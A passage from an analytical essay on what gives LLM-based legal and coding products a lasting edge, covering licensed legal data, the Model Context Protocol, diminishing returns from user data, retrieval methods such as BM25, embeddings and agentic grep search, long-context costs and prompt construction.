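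American court judgments show how quickly public data stops setting products apart. The nonprofit Free Law Project collects them in a database called CourtListener, which it connected to Claude in May 2026. Every account includes free access for software, according to its announcement, *CourtListener is now available inside Claude* (Free Law Project, 2026). In August, *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise* (Whiston, 2026) announced the same connection for Google's legal product. The service covers judgments, court filings and the network of citations between cases, so companies that use it also get some of the data cleaning for free.

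The rest of the cleaning can be expensive. Thomson Reuters (2026) reports that KeyCite, its service for checking whether a case is still good law, contains 1.4 billion signals, and that the company employs more than 2,600 experts on its legal AI. A start-up could not quickly reproduce this. But LexisNexis has a competing service, Shepard's, so a product maker that cannot use one may be able to use the other.

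Mandal and Sinha rate curated public data more highly, as part of one of the strongest moats. Their example is Accordance AI, which grounds its answers in a large library of tax law and accounting standards. But Accordance started only in 2024 and has raised $13 million, so a competitor with similar funding could probably assemble such a library too. What Accordance adds for each client, such as the history of past engagements, may protect it better.

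### What Harvey gets from LexisNexis

A licence can give a product useful answers without giving its maker the underlying data. Under an alliance announced in June 2025, lawyers can ask LexisNexis questions about American law without leaving Harvey (LexisNexis, 2025). LexisNexis's models write the answers on its own systems from its cases and statutes, Shepard's validates the citations, and Harvey receives the finished answers rather than a copy of the collection.

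LexisNexis also kept some material out of the arrangement. *The Future of Legal AI* (Muljadi, 2025), which answers customers' questions, lists secondary sources (works that explain the law), practical guidance, news and analytics among the content that Harvey does not include. Harvey users can see a signal of whether a case is still good law, but they need a LexisNexis subscription to open the full report on later cases that cite it. Lawyers who need more than Harvey includes have to continue in LexisNexis's own product.

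Other products also have this access. In June 2026, LexisNexis offered its assistant, Protégé, inside Microsoft 365 Copilot (LexisNexis, 2026). It has also allied with Luminance, which sells AI for company contracts. Companies without access to LexisNexis can use other suppliers, as Legora does by getting American legal content from Wolters Kluwer. In Barney's terms, Harvey's licensed content is valuable and hard to imitate, but it is not rare and it has substitutes.

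LexisNexis also competes directly with Harvey. On 27 October 2026 it expanded its product Lexis+ with Protégé so that lawyers can search legal content, news, court records and their firm's own knowledge from a single prompt box, according to The Legal Wire's *What's behind the Lexis+ with Protégé expansion* (2026). LexisNexis can therefore combine the customer's documents, which Harvey also reads, with publications it left out of the alliance. The 2025 announcement gives no fee, duration or conditions for ending the arrangement, so outsiders cannot judge from it how secure Harvey's access is.

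### The Model Context Protocol

A product maker that has permission to use data still needs software to fetch it. Makers used to write a separate connection for each source. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, lets one connection serve many products.

The data owner runs a program called an MCP server, which lists the operations it can perform, such as searching judgments or fetching a document, and describes each in plain language. The harness includes this list in the context. When the base model outputs a request for an operation, the harness passes the request to the server, which checks what the user is allowed to see and returns the result.

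Users of any compatible product can connect it to CourtListener just by pasting one address into its settings and signing in, according to Free Law Project's *Using the CourtListener MCP in Claude, ChatGPT, and Other AI Assistants*.

The saving grows with the number of products. If ten assistants each need their own connection to 26 data sources, engineers have to build and maintain 260 connections. With a shared standard, each assistant and each source needs to support it once, for a total of 36 implementations. Klein and Wieczorek generalize this to *n* components, where the number of connections can grow in proportion to *n*² without a standard and to *n* with one. Their result holds only if new versions of the standard keep working with old ones. A standard also doesn't remove the work of checking the answers, which may increase as a task draws on more sources.

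Legal software is an example of how this can weaken an advantage based on connections. Mandal and Sinha call Harvey's and Legora's links to document stores "hard-won" and consider them a barrier to entry that a well-funded rival could overcome in time. On 17 September 2026, OpenAI released a GPT-6 model for legal work and 26 plugins that connect ChatGPT to legal software. *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) identifies many of them, including plugins for the document stores iManage and NetDocuments, the contract system Ironclad, and CourtListener. ChatGPT, a general assistant, can now connect to several of the systems that specialist products had spent years linking to.

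Product makers have also begun to offer their products as connections for AI assistants. Since February 2026, Claude users have been able to run Harvey's legal workflows and get the results in Claude. Harvey's chief executive, Winston Weinberg, called this "another access point to Harvey" in Legal IT Insider's *From market meltdown to strategic realignment* (2026). In *Going Headless?*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) warn that the assistant's owner keeps considerable power even under an open standard, because it can decide which connected product its assistant tries first or build a replacement.

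Connections are likely to remain an obstacle where a customer's data sits in old software that nobody has adapted to MCP. If a company has spent a year linking its product to a hospital's thirty-year-old records system, a rival cannot add the same link by pasting in an address. The rival may still be able to buy the connection. Ambrogi (2026) reported in August, in *Harvey and PacerPro Announce Partnership To Connect Docket Data*, that Harvey reached law firms' litigation records through a partnership with PacerPro, a court-data company.

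### Owners can refuse or withdraw access

MCP makes it easier to connect to data but doesn't grant the right to use that data. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, the two largest legal publishers in this market, made different decisions about Claude in May 2026.

Thomson Reuters connected Claude to its legal assistant, CoCounsel Legal, through MCP. Claude users must connect a Thomson Reuters account to use it. Thomson Reuters expanded the connection in August, and it now returns work that cites Westlaw and Practical Law, the company's main legal collections. Thomson Reuters can therefore reach lawyers who prefer Claude and still control access to its library. Lexology, a smaller publisher, opened a similar connection to its regulatory information in October (Lexology, 2026).

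LexisNexis has been cautious about connecting its data to language models through MCP. *What We Learned from Evaluating MCP-Based Workflows for Authoritative Legal AI* (Dickason, 2026), by the company's chief technology officer, reports its comparison of language models alone, the same models with a LexisNexis MCP connection, and Lexis+ with Protégé. A connection fails the company's test if the model adds statutes or citations that LexisNexis did not supply, if a reader could mistake the model's own text for LexisNexis's, or if answers to a repeated question are inconsistent.

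Dickason denies that this is "a competitive posture". The concern is reasonable, because a lawyer who relies on an invented citation can face sanctions. But the article gives no error rates, and the decision also keeps customers in LexisNexis's own product. Eight days later, LexisNexis announced its service inside Microsoft's Copilot. A product maker that depends on a publisher has to accept the publisher's choice of partners, whatever the reasons for it.

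An owner can also tighten access that product makers already have. On 29 May 2025 Slack, the workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, changed the terms of its programming interface to prohibit outside companies from exporting messages in bulk or using them to train language models. Products such as Glean, which builds a searchable index of a company's files and messages, could no longer keep a full copy of a customer's Slack messages on the customer's consent alone.

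Slack's decision matters because the messages are the customer's own data. When a company keeps its records in another firm's software, a product maker needs permission from both firms to use them. Slack's owner, Salesforce, sells AI products too, so it has a commercial reason to restrict rivals. A maker that can only search messages one request at a time may also find it harder to answer questions that depend on the whole archive.

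### When the customer admits every rival

The customer's own records may be the most useful data, and no publisher can replace them. But the customer usually gains by letting several product makers read them.

Suppose a property company would pay $90 for a lease review by a product that can read its files, and $50 for a review by one that cannot. Each review costs either maker $30. If only one maker's product can read the files, its review creates $60 of value and its rival's creates $20. The rival could cut its price to $30 and leave the customer $20 better off, so the maker with access can charge at most $70 and earn up to $40 per review.

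If the customer then gives the rival the same access, both makers create $60 of value and competition pushes the price towards $30. The first maker therefore keeps its $40 only until the customer gives a rival access. After that, the customer keeps up to $60 per review instead of $20. Even if checking the rival's security costs $20,000, the customer can recover that after 500 reviews.

Law firms can already use the documents they keep in iManage with competing AI products. Harvey, Legora and ChatGPT all connect to it, and Thomson Reuters renewed and expanded its agreement with iManage in August 2026. *Making legal AI work with the systems firms already trust* (Ashraf, 2026) says that the systems of iManage's customers hold the history of matters and the experience of teams. Four competing products can therefore draw on the same archive. Each firm's archive is rare among law firms, which may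 help the firm win clients, but it isn't rare among the makers of legal software.

A maker in this position might still have the customer's permission to use its data, but this is the weakest advantage, since the customer can normally give the same permission to others and take it back. The maker's connection to the data is worth less wherever the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is available. The maker may also have built a cleaned index of the data, in which software has removed duplicates and labelled each document by type, client and date.

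A rival can probably rebuild most of that index cheaply. Five million documents averaging 2,000 tokens contain 10 billion tokens. At GLM-5.2's July 2026 prices, reading them all once would cost $14,000, and writing a 100-token label for each would add $2,200. The expensive part is whatever needed human judgement, such as deciding which of nine versions of a standard lease the company actually uses. A customer that has paid staff to make those decisions has good reason to demand the results in a form it can take elsewhere.

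The remaining source of advantage is the record of users' corrections. If lawyers using one product have rejected the same clause 300 times and explained why, a new product lacks that knowledge even if it can read every contract. This makes it harder for existing customers to switch. The record helps the maker win new customers only if it can use what it learned from one firm to improve the product for another.

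Contracts often restrict the use of customer data to improve a product. Muljadi states that Harvey does not train its models on client or firm data. Thomson Reuters promises not to share customer data beyond the customer's own environment or use it to train other companies' models. Hydari and Muzaffar note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also exclude business customers' data from training by default. A supplier can still learn which tools people use and where tasks fail, and outsiders find it hard to verify where such observation ends and training begins. But companies are often not allowed to use one customer's detailed corrections, which would improve a product most, to improve it for other customers.

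### Whether more users make a better product

A company that is allowed to combine its customers' data can hope for a self-reinforcing lead. More customers bring more data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more customers. Mandal and Sinha make this argument about expert decisions, claiming that every additional customer "widens the gap" between a product and its rivals.

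A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as others join. Each new telephone subscriber, for example, is another person to call. Data can produce a similar effect, but in *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright consider it usually weaker than a network effect and less likely to lock customers in. Their earlier article sets out seven factors that determine whether learning from data protects a firm from competitors.

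The first two concern how much the data improves the product. TikTok's recommendations are a large part of its appeal. People choose a television mainly for its picture and size, so a manufacturer gains little from knowing what they watch. The benefit also has to keep growing as more data comes in. A smart thermostat learns a household's habits after modest use, and Nest, which made the first one, now faces strong competition from ecobee and Honeywell.

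Data must also stay useful for long enough, which it tends to do where rare cases matter, such as a dust storm for a driverless car. Covering rare cases can be worth much more than the gain in accuracy suggests. A collision-warning system might reach 90% accuracy after moderate use and need far more use to reach 99.99%, but drivers may not trust it with their lives until it does.

Hagiu and Wright also compare how much each firm can still learn. Suppose one more customer's data is worth $5 to a new company with a better learning method and only $1 to the market leader. The new company can justify a discount of up to $5 to win that customer, while the leader can justify only $1. Over time, the new company may catch up despite starting with less data. *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) presents a formal model of this competition, in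 which customers' expectations about who will win also affect the result.

Rivals may be able to copy an improvement without the data behind it. If usage records lead a software company to redesign a menu, competitors can see the new menu and copy it. The way a call centre uses customer feedback to match difficult calls with experienced staff is harder to copy because rivals cannot see it. Rivals may also find similar data elsewhere. VAAK, a Tokyo start-up, used 100,000 hours of shop footage to train software that spots shoplifting, but other start-ups can obtain such footage fairly easily.

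The final factor is which customers get a better product from the data. Within-user learning improves the product only for the customer who supplied the data, as with the thermostat, and helps a firm keep that customer. Across-user learning improves it for others too. Each driver who uses Waze, for example, improves its traffic predictions for everyone, which helps Waze win new users. Hagiu and Wright think a firm is safest when it has both kinds of learning. The contracts that law firms sign tend to allow within-user learning but restrict across-user learning.

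### How fast the returns diminish

Web search offers unusually good evidence on the value of extra data, because clicks show which results people chose. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) measured how often people clicked the top result for 43,991 search terms that were new to Microsoft's Bing, as Bing collected more data on each term. To separate learning from other causes, such as fading interest in a news story, they counted only the changes in clicks that came from Bing replacing its top result.

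They fitted the following curve, where *n* is the number of earlier searches for a term:

gain in click rate = 0.0056 × (n^0.0542 − 1) / 0.0542

This is close to a logarithm, so each tenfold increase in searches adds a roughly similar amount. The curve gives these gains:

| Searches for the term | Gain since the first search (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 |
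| 10,000 | 6.7 |

The first nine extra searches add 1.4 percentage points, while the last 9,000 in the table add only 2.0. Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to all of Google's data would raise Bing's click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this part of their research more speculative than the rest because it relies on strong assumptions and applies results from new search terms to common ones. A larger firm could still gain from rare searches, since terms entered fewer than 100 times in a year made up more than 38.7% of Bing's searches.

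Better results may not attract many users either. In an experiment with 2,354 people, Allcott and colleagues paid some participants to try Bing and secretly reversed the order of its results for some of that group. Bing's share of use fell by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from no effect to a fall of about nine points.

Familiarity had a clearer effect. Of the Google users who accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks, 33% chose to keep it afterwards. In the researchers' simulations, Bing's market share rose from 11% to 24% when users were attentive, could switch without effort and judged its quality correctly. Giving Bing Google's data hardly changed its share. Much of the apparent advantage from data may therefore come from being the product people already use.

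In February 2024, Manne and Auer observed in *From Data Myths to Data Reality* that Google, Meta, Apple and Amazon had been unable to use their huge stores of data to beat generative AI start-ups such as OpenAI and Midjourney. Google has since become one of the leading model developers, so the example shows only that a large archive did not guarantee an early lead.

### What carries over to LLM-based products

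The curve probably has the same shape for legal products, because common mistakes appear early. After a few hundred corrected contracts, a maker is likely to have seen most of the errors its product makes every day. The exact numbers from Bing do not apply, because many people type the same short search and click without effort, while lawyers ask long questions that rarely repeat and correct only some of the answers. A maker may learn more from one explained correction than from a thousand clicks, but it gets far fewer corrections, and the outcome of a contract may take years to emerge.

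A base model also starts with much of what an older product had to learn from its users. Speech recognition went through a similar change. Programs such as Dragon once had to adapt to each speaker's voice, which gave their makers an advantage with existing users. Then researchers trained systems on large shared collections of speech, and many companies could offer good recognition to people they had never recorded.

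Usage records are most worth collecting where rare mistakes are expensive. Suppose a dangerous clause appears in one contract in 10,000. A product that reviews 1,000 contracts a month will encounter it about once every ten months, while one that reviews 100,000 will encounter it about ten times a month. The maker of the busier product can find and correct mistakes in handling the clause much sooner, provided its customers let it learn from their contracts and the next base model doesn't already recognise the clause.

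## Retrieval: how it works and how much it adds

A product that has permission to read a client's four hundred supply contracts still has to find the few passages that answer the lawyer's question. If two products use the same model and the same files, then by premise 2 the one with better retrieval should give noticeably better answers. How much better depends on how often the weaker product misses a passage and how well the model answers without it.

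### How a search index works

Before anyone asks a question, the usual pipeline cuts each document into chunks, because a whole contract covers too many subjects to compare with a one-line question. *Keyword search is all you need* (2026), which compares two ways of searching documents, uses chunks of 300 tokens with a 20% overlap, so a sentence cut off at the end of one chunk usually appears whole in the next. Chunks of fixed length can still separate a clause from its exceptions. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, cuts programs at natural boundaries such as the end of a function, according to the *Semantic & agentic search* page of its documentation. Legal software can similarly cut contracts between clauses.

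Keyword search ranks chunks by the words they share with the question. The standard formula, BM25, gives a word more weight if it is frequent in the chunk and rare in the collection. "Supplier" appears in all four hundred contracts and hardly affects the ranking, whereas "novation" (replacing one party to a contract with another) may appear in only six and so carry more weight. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) explains that matching words takes almost no computing but fails when the question and the document use different words for the same thing.

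Search by embeddings deals with that problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and a separate model produces it. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and software usually measures the similarity by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Real embeddings often contain a thousand numbers or more, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the lawyer's question about change of control has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), a clause about "the sale of a majority of the shares" has (0.8, 0.6), and a clause about delivery dates has (1, 0). The question's similarity to the share-sale clause is 0.96, and to the delivery clause 0.60. The search ranks the share-sale clause higher, even though that clause doesn't contain the word "control". The search may also return a clause about who owns the goods in transit, which is close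 in meaning but useless to the lawyer.

Many products run both searches and merge the results. A common method, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only each chunk's position in the two lists:

score = 1 / (60 + keyword rank) + 1 / (60 + embedding rank)

A chunk that comes third by keywords and fifth by embeddings scores 0.031. One that comes first by keywords but doesn't appear in the embedding results scores 0.016, so it ranks lower.

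A reranker then processes the question together with each of the best hundred or so chunks and reorders them. This lets it assess whether a clause answers this particular question, which an embedding computed months earlier can't capture. Processing the question with every chunk in the collection would be slow, so products rerank only the chunks that the faster searches have found.

The search must also leave out anything the user isn't allowed to see. If it picks the best thirty chunks and then removes those behind an ethical wall, the lawyer may be left with four. Excluding restricted chunks before ranking avoids this. Cursor lets colleagues share an index so new users don't have to wait for a fresh one. According to Plushcap's *January 2026 Summaries* (2026), Cursor compares cryptographic fingerprints of the files to limit each person to code they are authorised to see.

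### From recall to accuracy

Recall at *k* is the share of all relevant passages that appear among the first *k* results. Suppose eight of the client's contracts contain a change-of-control clause. If the first ten results include four of these clauses, recall at 10 is 50%. If the first thirty include six, recall at 30 is 75%. A product can raise recall by returning more results, but the model then has more to read.

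Anthropic used this measure in September 2024 to show how much each stage of the pipeline contributed. With embeddings alone, the first twenty results missed 5.7% of the relevant passages. When a model added a short note to each chunk explaining where it fits in the document, the figure fell to 3.7%. Adding keyword search reduced it to 2.9%, and then adding reranking reduced it to 1.9%.

A simple formula relates finding passages to answering questions. Let *r* be the chance that the search finds the passage a question needs, *a* the model's accuracy with that passage, and *b* its accuracy without it. Then:

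accuracy = r·a + (1 − r)·b

Suppose *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.3. If better retrieval raises *r* from 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy rises from 0.72 to 0.84. The gain of 0.12 is the rise in *r* multiplied by the difference between *a* and *b*. If a stronger model, or one with built-in web search, raises *b* to 0.6, the same improvement in retrieval raises accuracy only from 0.81 to 0.87, half the earlier gain.

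With the original values of *a* and *b*, Anthropic's improvement in recall from 94.3% to 98.1% would raise accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. The gain is small, even though missed passages fall by two-thirds, because the first version already missed few of them.

Retrieval quality matters more when a question needs several passages. If an answer depends on eight clauses and the search has an independent 90% chance of finding each one, it finds all eight only 43% of the time. With a 98% chance for each clause, it finds all eight 85% of the time. A lawyer who wants a complete list of risky contracts therefore benefits much more from better retrieval than one who asks for the notice period in a single lease.

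### Clinical questions with and without the source

Wang and Chen (2025) measured quantities close to *a* and *b* in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*. They used about 8,500 questions drawn from the abstracts of Cochrane reviews, which summarise the research on a medical treatment. Each answer could be yes, no or not enough evidence. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered the questions under four conditions.

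| Text given to GPT-4o-mini | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.3% |
| The abstract behind the question | 91.6% |
| Three abstracts from a search of PubMed, excluding that one | 79.9% |
| A random abstract | 58.1% |

PubMed is a public index of medical research. With *a* = 0.916 and *b* = 0.603, the formula gives *r* = 0.63 for the PubMed search, meaning the search helped as much as finding the right abstract 63% of the time would have.

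The value of *b* is less impressive than it looks. About 61% of the correct answers were "yes", so always answering yes would have matched the score GPT-4o-mini got without any text. The value of *a* is probably inflated too, because another model wrote the questions from these same abstracts.

GPT-5, a much stronger model, scored 67.8% without any text. Its accuracy was 59.1% on reviews with fewer than ten citations and 79.1% on those with more than a hundred. Retrieval should therefore help most with obscure material, which a model is least likely to have learned in training. A client's private contracts are an extreme case, where *b* may be no better than chance.

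Wang and Chen also report that the PubMed search raised GPT-5's accuracy to 75.2%, but this overstates the gain. They retested only 500 questions that GPT-5 had got wrong and assumed it would still get all the others right. GPT-5 answered 23% of the 500 correctly with the search, but it also answered 10% correctly with a random abstract, probably because its answers vary from one run to the next. Subtracting that 10% reduces the gain from 7 points to about 4.

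### Letting the model search

In the pipeline above, the harness searches once and the model reads whatever comes back. In agentic search, the model writes the queries, reads the results and decides what to look for next. Suppose it searches the four hundred contracts for "change of control" and finds five clauses. One contract defines "Ownership Event", so the model searches for that and finds two more. Another refers to a master agreement, which the model then reads. A single search based on the lawyer's wording could easily have missed the two extra clauses and the master agreement.

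The set-up for agentic search can be very simple. *A-RAG* (2026) gives a model a keyword search tool. The tool's description calls for one to three words at a time and lists "Albert Einstein" as a good query and "the person who invented the telephone" as a bad one. In *SagaScale* (2026), a test on full-length novels, agentic search outperformed a single search for nearly every model.

An agent can search with embeddings or search the files directly, typically with grep, the standard command for listing every line that contains a given word or pattern. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 830 difficult research questions and a collection of about 100,000 documents, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both agents. The agent with embedding search answered 69.0% of the questions correctly at a total cost of $1,440, while the agent with only grep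 and similar commands answered 80.0% correctly for $1,016. The second agent ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programmers, which may account for part of its lead.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 of the questions with a much cheaper model, GPT-5.4 nano.

| Search tool | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 keyword ranking | 32% | 5.3 cents |
| Embeddings | 45% | 5.0 cents |
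| Grep and reading files | 61% | 3.6 cents |
| Full command line | 73% | 10.2 cents |

The agent with the full command line found on average only 28% of the documents relevant to a question, while the one with embeddings found 57%. The command-line agent still did better, because it made more use of what it found, checking exact phrases and following names from one passage to another. In the formula, its *r* was lower but its *a* was much higher. Recall is therefore a poor way to compare products whose models read in different ways.

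Working without an index becomes impractical as the collection grows. When Li and colleagues doubled the number of documents to 200,000, the Sonnet agent's accuracy fell by 13.6 points and its average number of tool calls rose from 39 to 87. With 400,000 documents it answered only 37.5% of questions correctly. A law firm's archive may contain millions of documents, but if a product can identify the client and matter a question concerns, it can narrow the search to a few hundred, and grep may then be enough.

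Sen and colleagues found a less consistent advantage for grep. They asked five models 116 questions about long chat histories, in several harnesses. When the search results went straight into the context, grep beat embeddings in all ten combinations of model and harness, by between 2 and 23 points. When the harness saved the results to a file for the model to open, embeddings won in five of the ten. They acknowledge that the test favours grep because many of the answers were exact dates or phrases from the chats.

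Scores in these experiments also vary for reasons unrelated to the search method. Claude Opus 4.6, using grep in Claude Code on the complete histories, scored 76.7% in one experiment and 94.0% in another that appears to have used the same conditions. That difference is larger than most of the gaps between grep and embeddings, so the experiments do not show which is better.

Finding the right text can also be only a small part of the task. CNCF's *Benchmarking AI agent retrieval strategies on Kubernetes bug fixes* (2026) describes an engineer's tests on real faults in Kubernetes, a large program for running other software. Agents often found the right files but misjudged how far the problem extended or failed to connect changes across files. The engineer had expected that agents with the right files would usually fix the fault. Better retrieval adds little in such cases because *a* is low.

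### Search by meaning in coding products

Two coding products have tested whether embeddings improve an agent that already has grep. On 6 November 2025, Cursor reported that adding embeddings made its agent 12.5% more accurate on average at answering questions about code. AIgazine's *AI code search gets smarter while crypto mining faces tax pressure* reports that the gains ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 23.5% for Composer, Cursor's own model.

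Cursor also tested embedding search by giving it to only some users. The average user saw little improvement, despite the 12.5% gain on test questions. ZenML's *Enhancing AI Coding Agent Performance with Custom Semantic Search* (2025) reports that the share of the agent's code that users kept rose by only 0.3% overall and by 2.6% in large projects. According to AI Engineer (2026), "large" meant at least 1,000 files, and users without embedding search sent 2.2% more dissatisfied follow-up messages. It adds that many requests need no search by meaning, so the gains could be larger on those that do.

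Later evidence suggests that the benefit has shrunk. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports that adding semantic search let the company's agent finish tasks in 2% less time, with no change in quality. In July 2026 a Cursor user asked on the company's forum, in *Semantic search isn't being used / isn't in agent toolset?*, why the agent used only grep and file reads. Cursor replied that this was normal, especially with newer models such as Composer 2.5, which it had tuned for that kind of search. It added that the index still helps, but grep is often faster and more accurate in a project of about 250 files, like this user's.

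Cursor trained its embedding model on records of its agent's past sessions, which outsiders could not obtain. This kind of asset counts as an advantage under the context argument, and it improved the product. Within about eight months, however, Cursor's agent was relying mainly on a search method that is free to everyone.

### Sending the model everything

Without retrieval, a product maker would have to put all the documents in the context, where they may not fit and would cost more to process. Claude Fable 5 accepts up to a million tokens, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5*. If the client's contracts average 10,000 tokens, only a hundred of the four hundred would fit. At $10 per million input tokens, including those hundred would cost $10 per question for input alone, compared with 9 cents for thirty passages of 300 tokens. For 10,000 questions a month, that is $100,000 compared with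 $900. Suppliers often charge less for text they have recently processed, but even with a 90% discount the hundred contracts would cost $1 per question.

The supplier's costs also rise with context length. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, measured the cost of running three open-weight models on rented chips. Each output token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a context limit of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. Most buyers don't see this difference because suppliers quote a single price per token.

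Long inputs can also reduce accuracy. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) padded exam questions with irrelevant essays up to 30,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, could still repeat 970 of 1,000 questions word for word, yet its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Larger models of the time also lost accuracy on many tasks, even when the padding was blank space. GPT-4o's score on school mathematics fell by 7 to 8.5 points. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) found declines with length in all 18 models it tested. Chroma sells search software, so it benefits if long contexts work badly, but the academic results are consistent with its findings.

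By 2026 the best models coped much better. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) used questions whose facts were scattered through up to 32,000 tokens of old books. It cut each input to a quarter of its length in two ways. One removed the middle regardless of what it contained, and the other kept every needed fact and shortened only the surrounding text.

| Model | Full text | Middle removed | Padding shortened, facts kept |
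|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 5.8% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 15.8% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5% | 28.3% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% | 30.8% | 95.0% |

Selecting passages perfectly raised the scores of the two weaker models by 8 to 10 points and made no significant difference to the two stronger ones. Careless selection lowered the scores of all four, and GPT-5.5's fell by more than 60 points. With a strong model and an input of this size, poor retrieval is much worse than none, and the main reason to select passages is to save money.

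Strong models still do worse on some tasks as inputs get longer. *LEAPS* (2026) found that between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, models stayed fairly reliable at recalling a stated fact but got steadily worse at tracking something that changes through the text. Working out a contract's notice period after five amendments requires this kind of tracking. On a test of following links through a long list, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's more restricted sister model to Fable 5, scored 91.1 out of 100 with up to 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with up to a million, according to Agentpedia. Longer versions of this test also contain more links to follow, as Chroma points out, so length is not the only cause of the drop.

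Cheaper models tend to lose more accuracy as the text they are given gets longer. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the accuracy of GLM 4.5 Air, an open-weight model, fell from 92% with 32,000 tokens of documents to 72% with 128,000. When asked about things the documents didn't contain, it made up answers 12% of the time, up from 3%. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that two newer open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, still lost accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens and made least use of evidence in the middle of the text. *LOCA-bench* (2026) tested agents on increasingly long material and found that the leading closed models were two to three times as accurate as open ones at the longest settings. A product maker that saves money by using an open-weight model therefore has more to gain from good retrieval.

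Belcak and colleagues compared giving models the full text of long documents with letting them read selectively. For selective reading, they stored the documents as files, gave the model simple commands for reading parts of them, and kept its context short. On seven sets of questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 1 and 31 points higher when it read selectively. Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 0.4 points lower and 40 points higher, but some of the full texts exceeded its limit of 200,000 tokens, which probably explains the largest gains. Selective reading cut the estimated cost by a factor of at least about four, and by more than 200 in one case. These estimates assume that suppliers would charge less for shorter contexts, which they generally don't yet do.

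Selective reading is still retrieval, so long contexts don't remove the need to select passages. But the base model does most of the selection with commands that any competitor can provide, and as models improve, selection requires less special software.

Retrieving only some of the records is risky when every record matters. *AgentLongBench* (2026) used puzzles that could be solved only by using every earlier step, and models given the whole history usually did better than those that relied on retrieval or a separate memory system. A contract review can also depend on every record. To list every contract that the other party can cancel, the harness could send all four hundred to the model one at a time. Reading all 4 million tokens would cost $40 with Claude Fable 5, or $5.60 at the July price of GLM-5.2. Either amount is small compared with what missing a contract could cost in a company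 sale.

### What a product maker can buy

Most of the pipeline is available ready-made. Amazon sells a managed service that splits documents, creates embeddings and searches them. *Keyword search is all you need* uses this service as its baseline. Snowflake's *Semantic code search* describes a tool that searches by keywords, by meaning or by both, and builds its own index the first time an agent uses it. GitLab's *Semantic Code Search* explains how agents can search code by meaning through the Model Context Protocol. The command-line search tool grep is free. A competitor that uses these parts can probably match the basic search of an established product within weeks.

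Embedding models are also for sale, but a general one may work badly on specialised text. GitHub trained its own for code, using a mixture that was 36.7% Python and 19.0% Java. A company whose customers use rare programming languages, or write medical notes full of local abbreviations, might need to do the same. Cursor's experience suggests first checking whether a newer model with plain keyword search works just as well.

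Knowledge of the field matters most in choosing the right passage. A search for a lease's notice period may return the draft, the signed version and an amendment that replaced both, all in nearly identical wording. Chroma found that even one such near-match reduced models' accuracy. Somebody has to tell the software that the amendment prevails, that an unsigned draft doesn't count, and that a clause beginning "subject to section 14" is of little use without section 14. Some of these rules are common to all contracts, and a rival's lawyers will know them too. Others are specific to one customer, such as where it stores signed copies.

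The maker also needs test questions for which experts have marked the correct passages, because without them it cannot calculate recall or tell whether a change has helped. Suppose a lawyer needs 20 minutes to mark the passages for each question. A set of 300 questions would take 100 hours and cost $30,000 at $300 an hour. A well-funded rival could easily pay that but would have more trouble choosing the questions, since the most useful ones are those that real users asked and the product got wrong.

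## Prompt construction: what it adds and how easily it is copied

After retrieval finds thirty passages in the client's contracts, the harness has to combine them with everything else the model needs to answer the lawyer's question. Two products with the same model and the same passages can put very different text around those passages. Premise 2 holds only if this text improves the answers, and premise 3 holds only if rivals have trouble copying it.

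### The parts of a prompt

Suppose the legal product sends the following material along with the question.

| Part | What it contains | Tokens | What a rival needs to reproduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role and rules | Help lawyers review contracts, cite a clause for every statement, say when a contract is silent | 400 | An afternoon |
| Task definition | What counts as a change of control, including the sale of a parent company | 600 | A lawyer who knows the field |
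| Examples | Two questions with good answers | 1,500 | The same lawyer |
| Retrieved passages | Thirty extracts from the client's contracts | 9,000 | The client's permission and a search system |
| Tool descriptions | How to search for more clauses or check a court decision | 1,200 | The tools themselves |
| History | Earlier questions on this sale and the lawyer's corrections | 2,000 | The lawyer's past use of the product |
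| Output format | A list with contract, clause number, quotation and risk | 200 | A few minutes |

The lengths are invented, but they illustrate how little of a prompt may be the maker's own fixed text. The passages and the history take up 11,000 of the 14,900 tokens, and the other 3,900 are the same for every client.

Some of the standing text in a prompt is useless without resources outside the prompt. For example, a model can use a tool description to request a check on a court decision, but the request fails unless the product's maker has a contract with a service that performs the check.

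### Context engineering

On a long task, the model's searches, tool results and drafts soon add up to more text than the product's maker wants to send with each call. Context engineering means deciding what to put in the context, what to summarise and what to drop. Anthropic's 2025 guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* distinguishes it from prompt engineering, which is mainly about writing good instructions.

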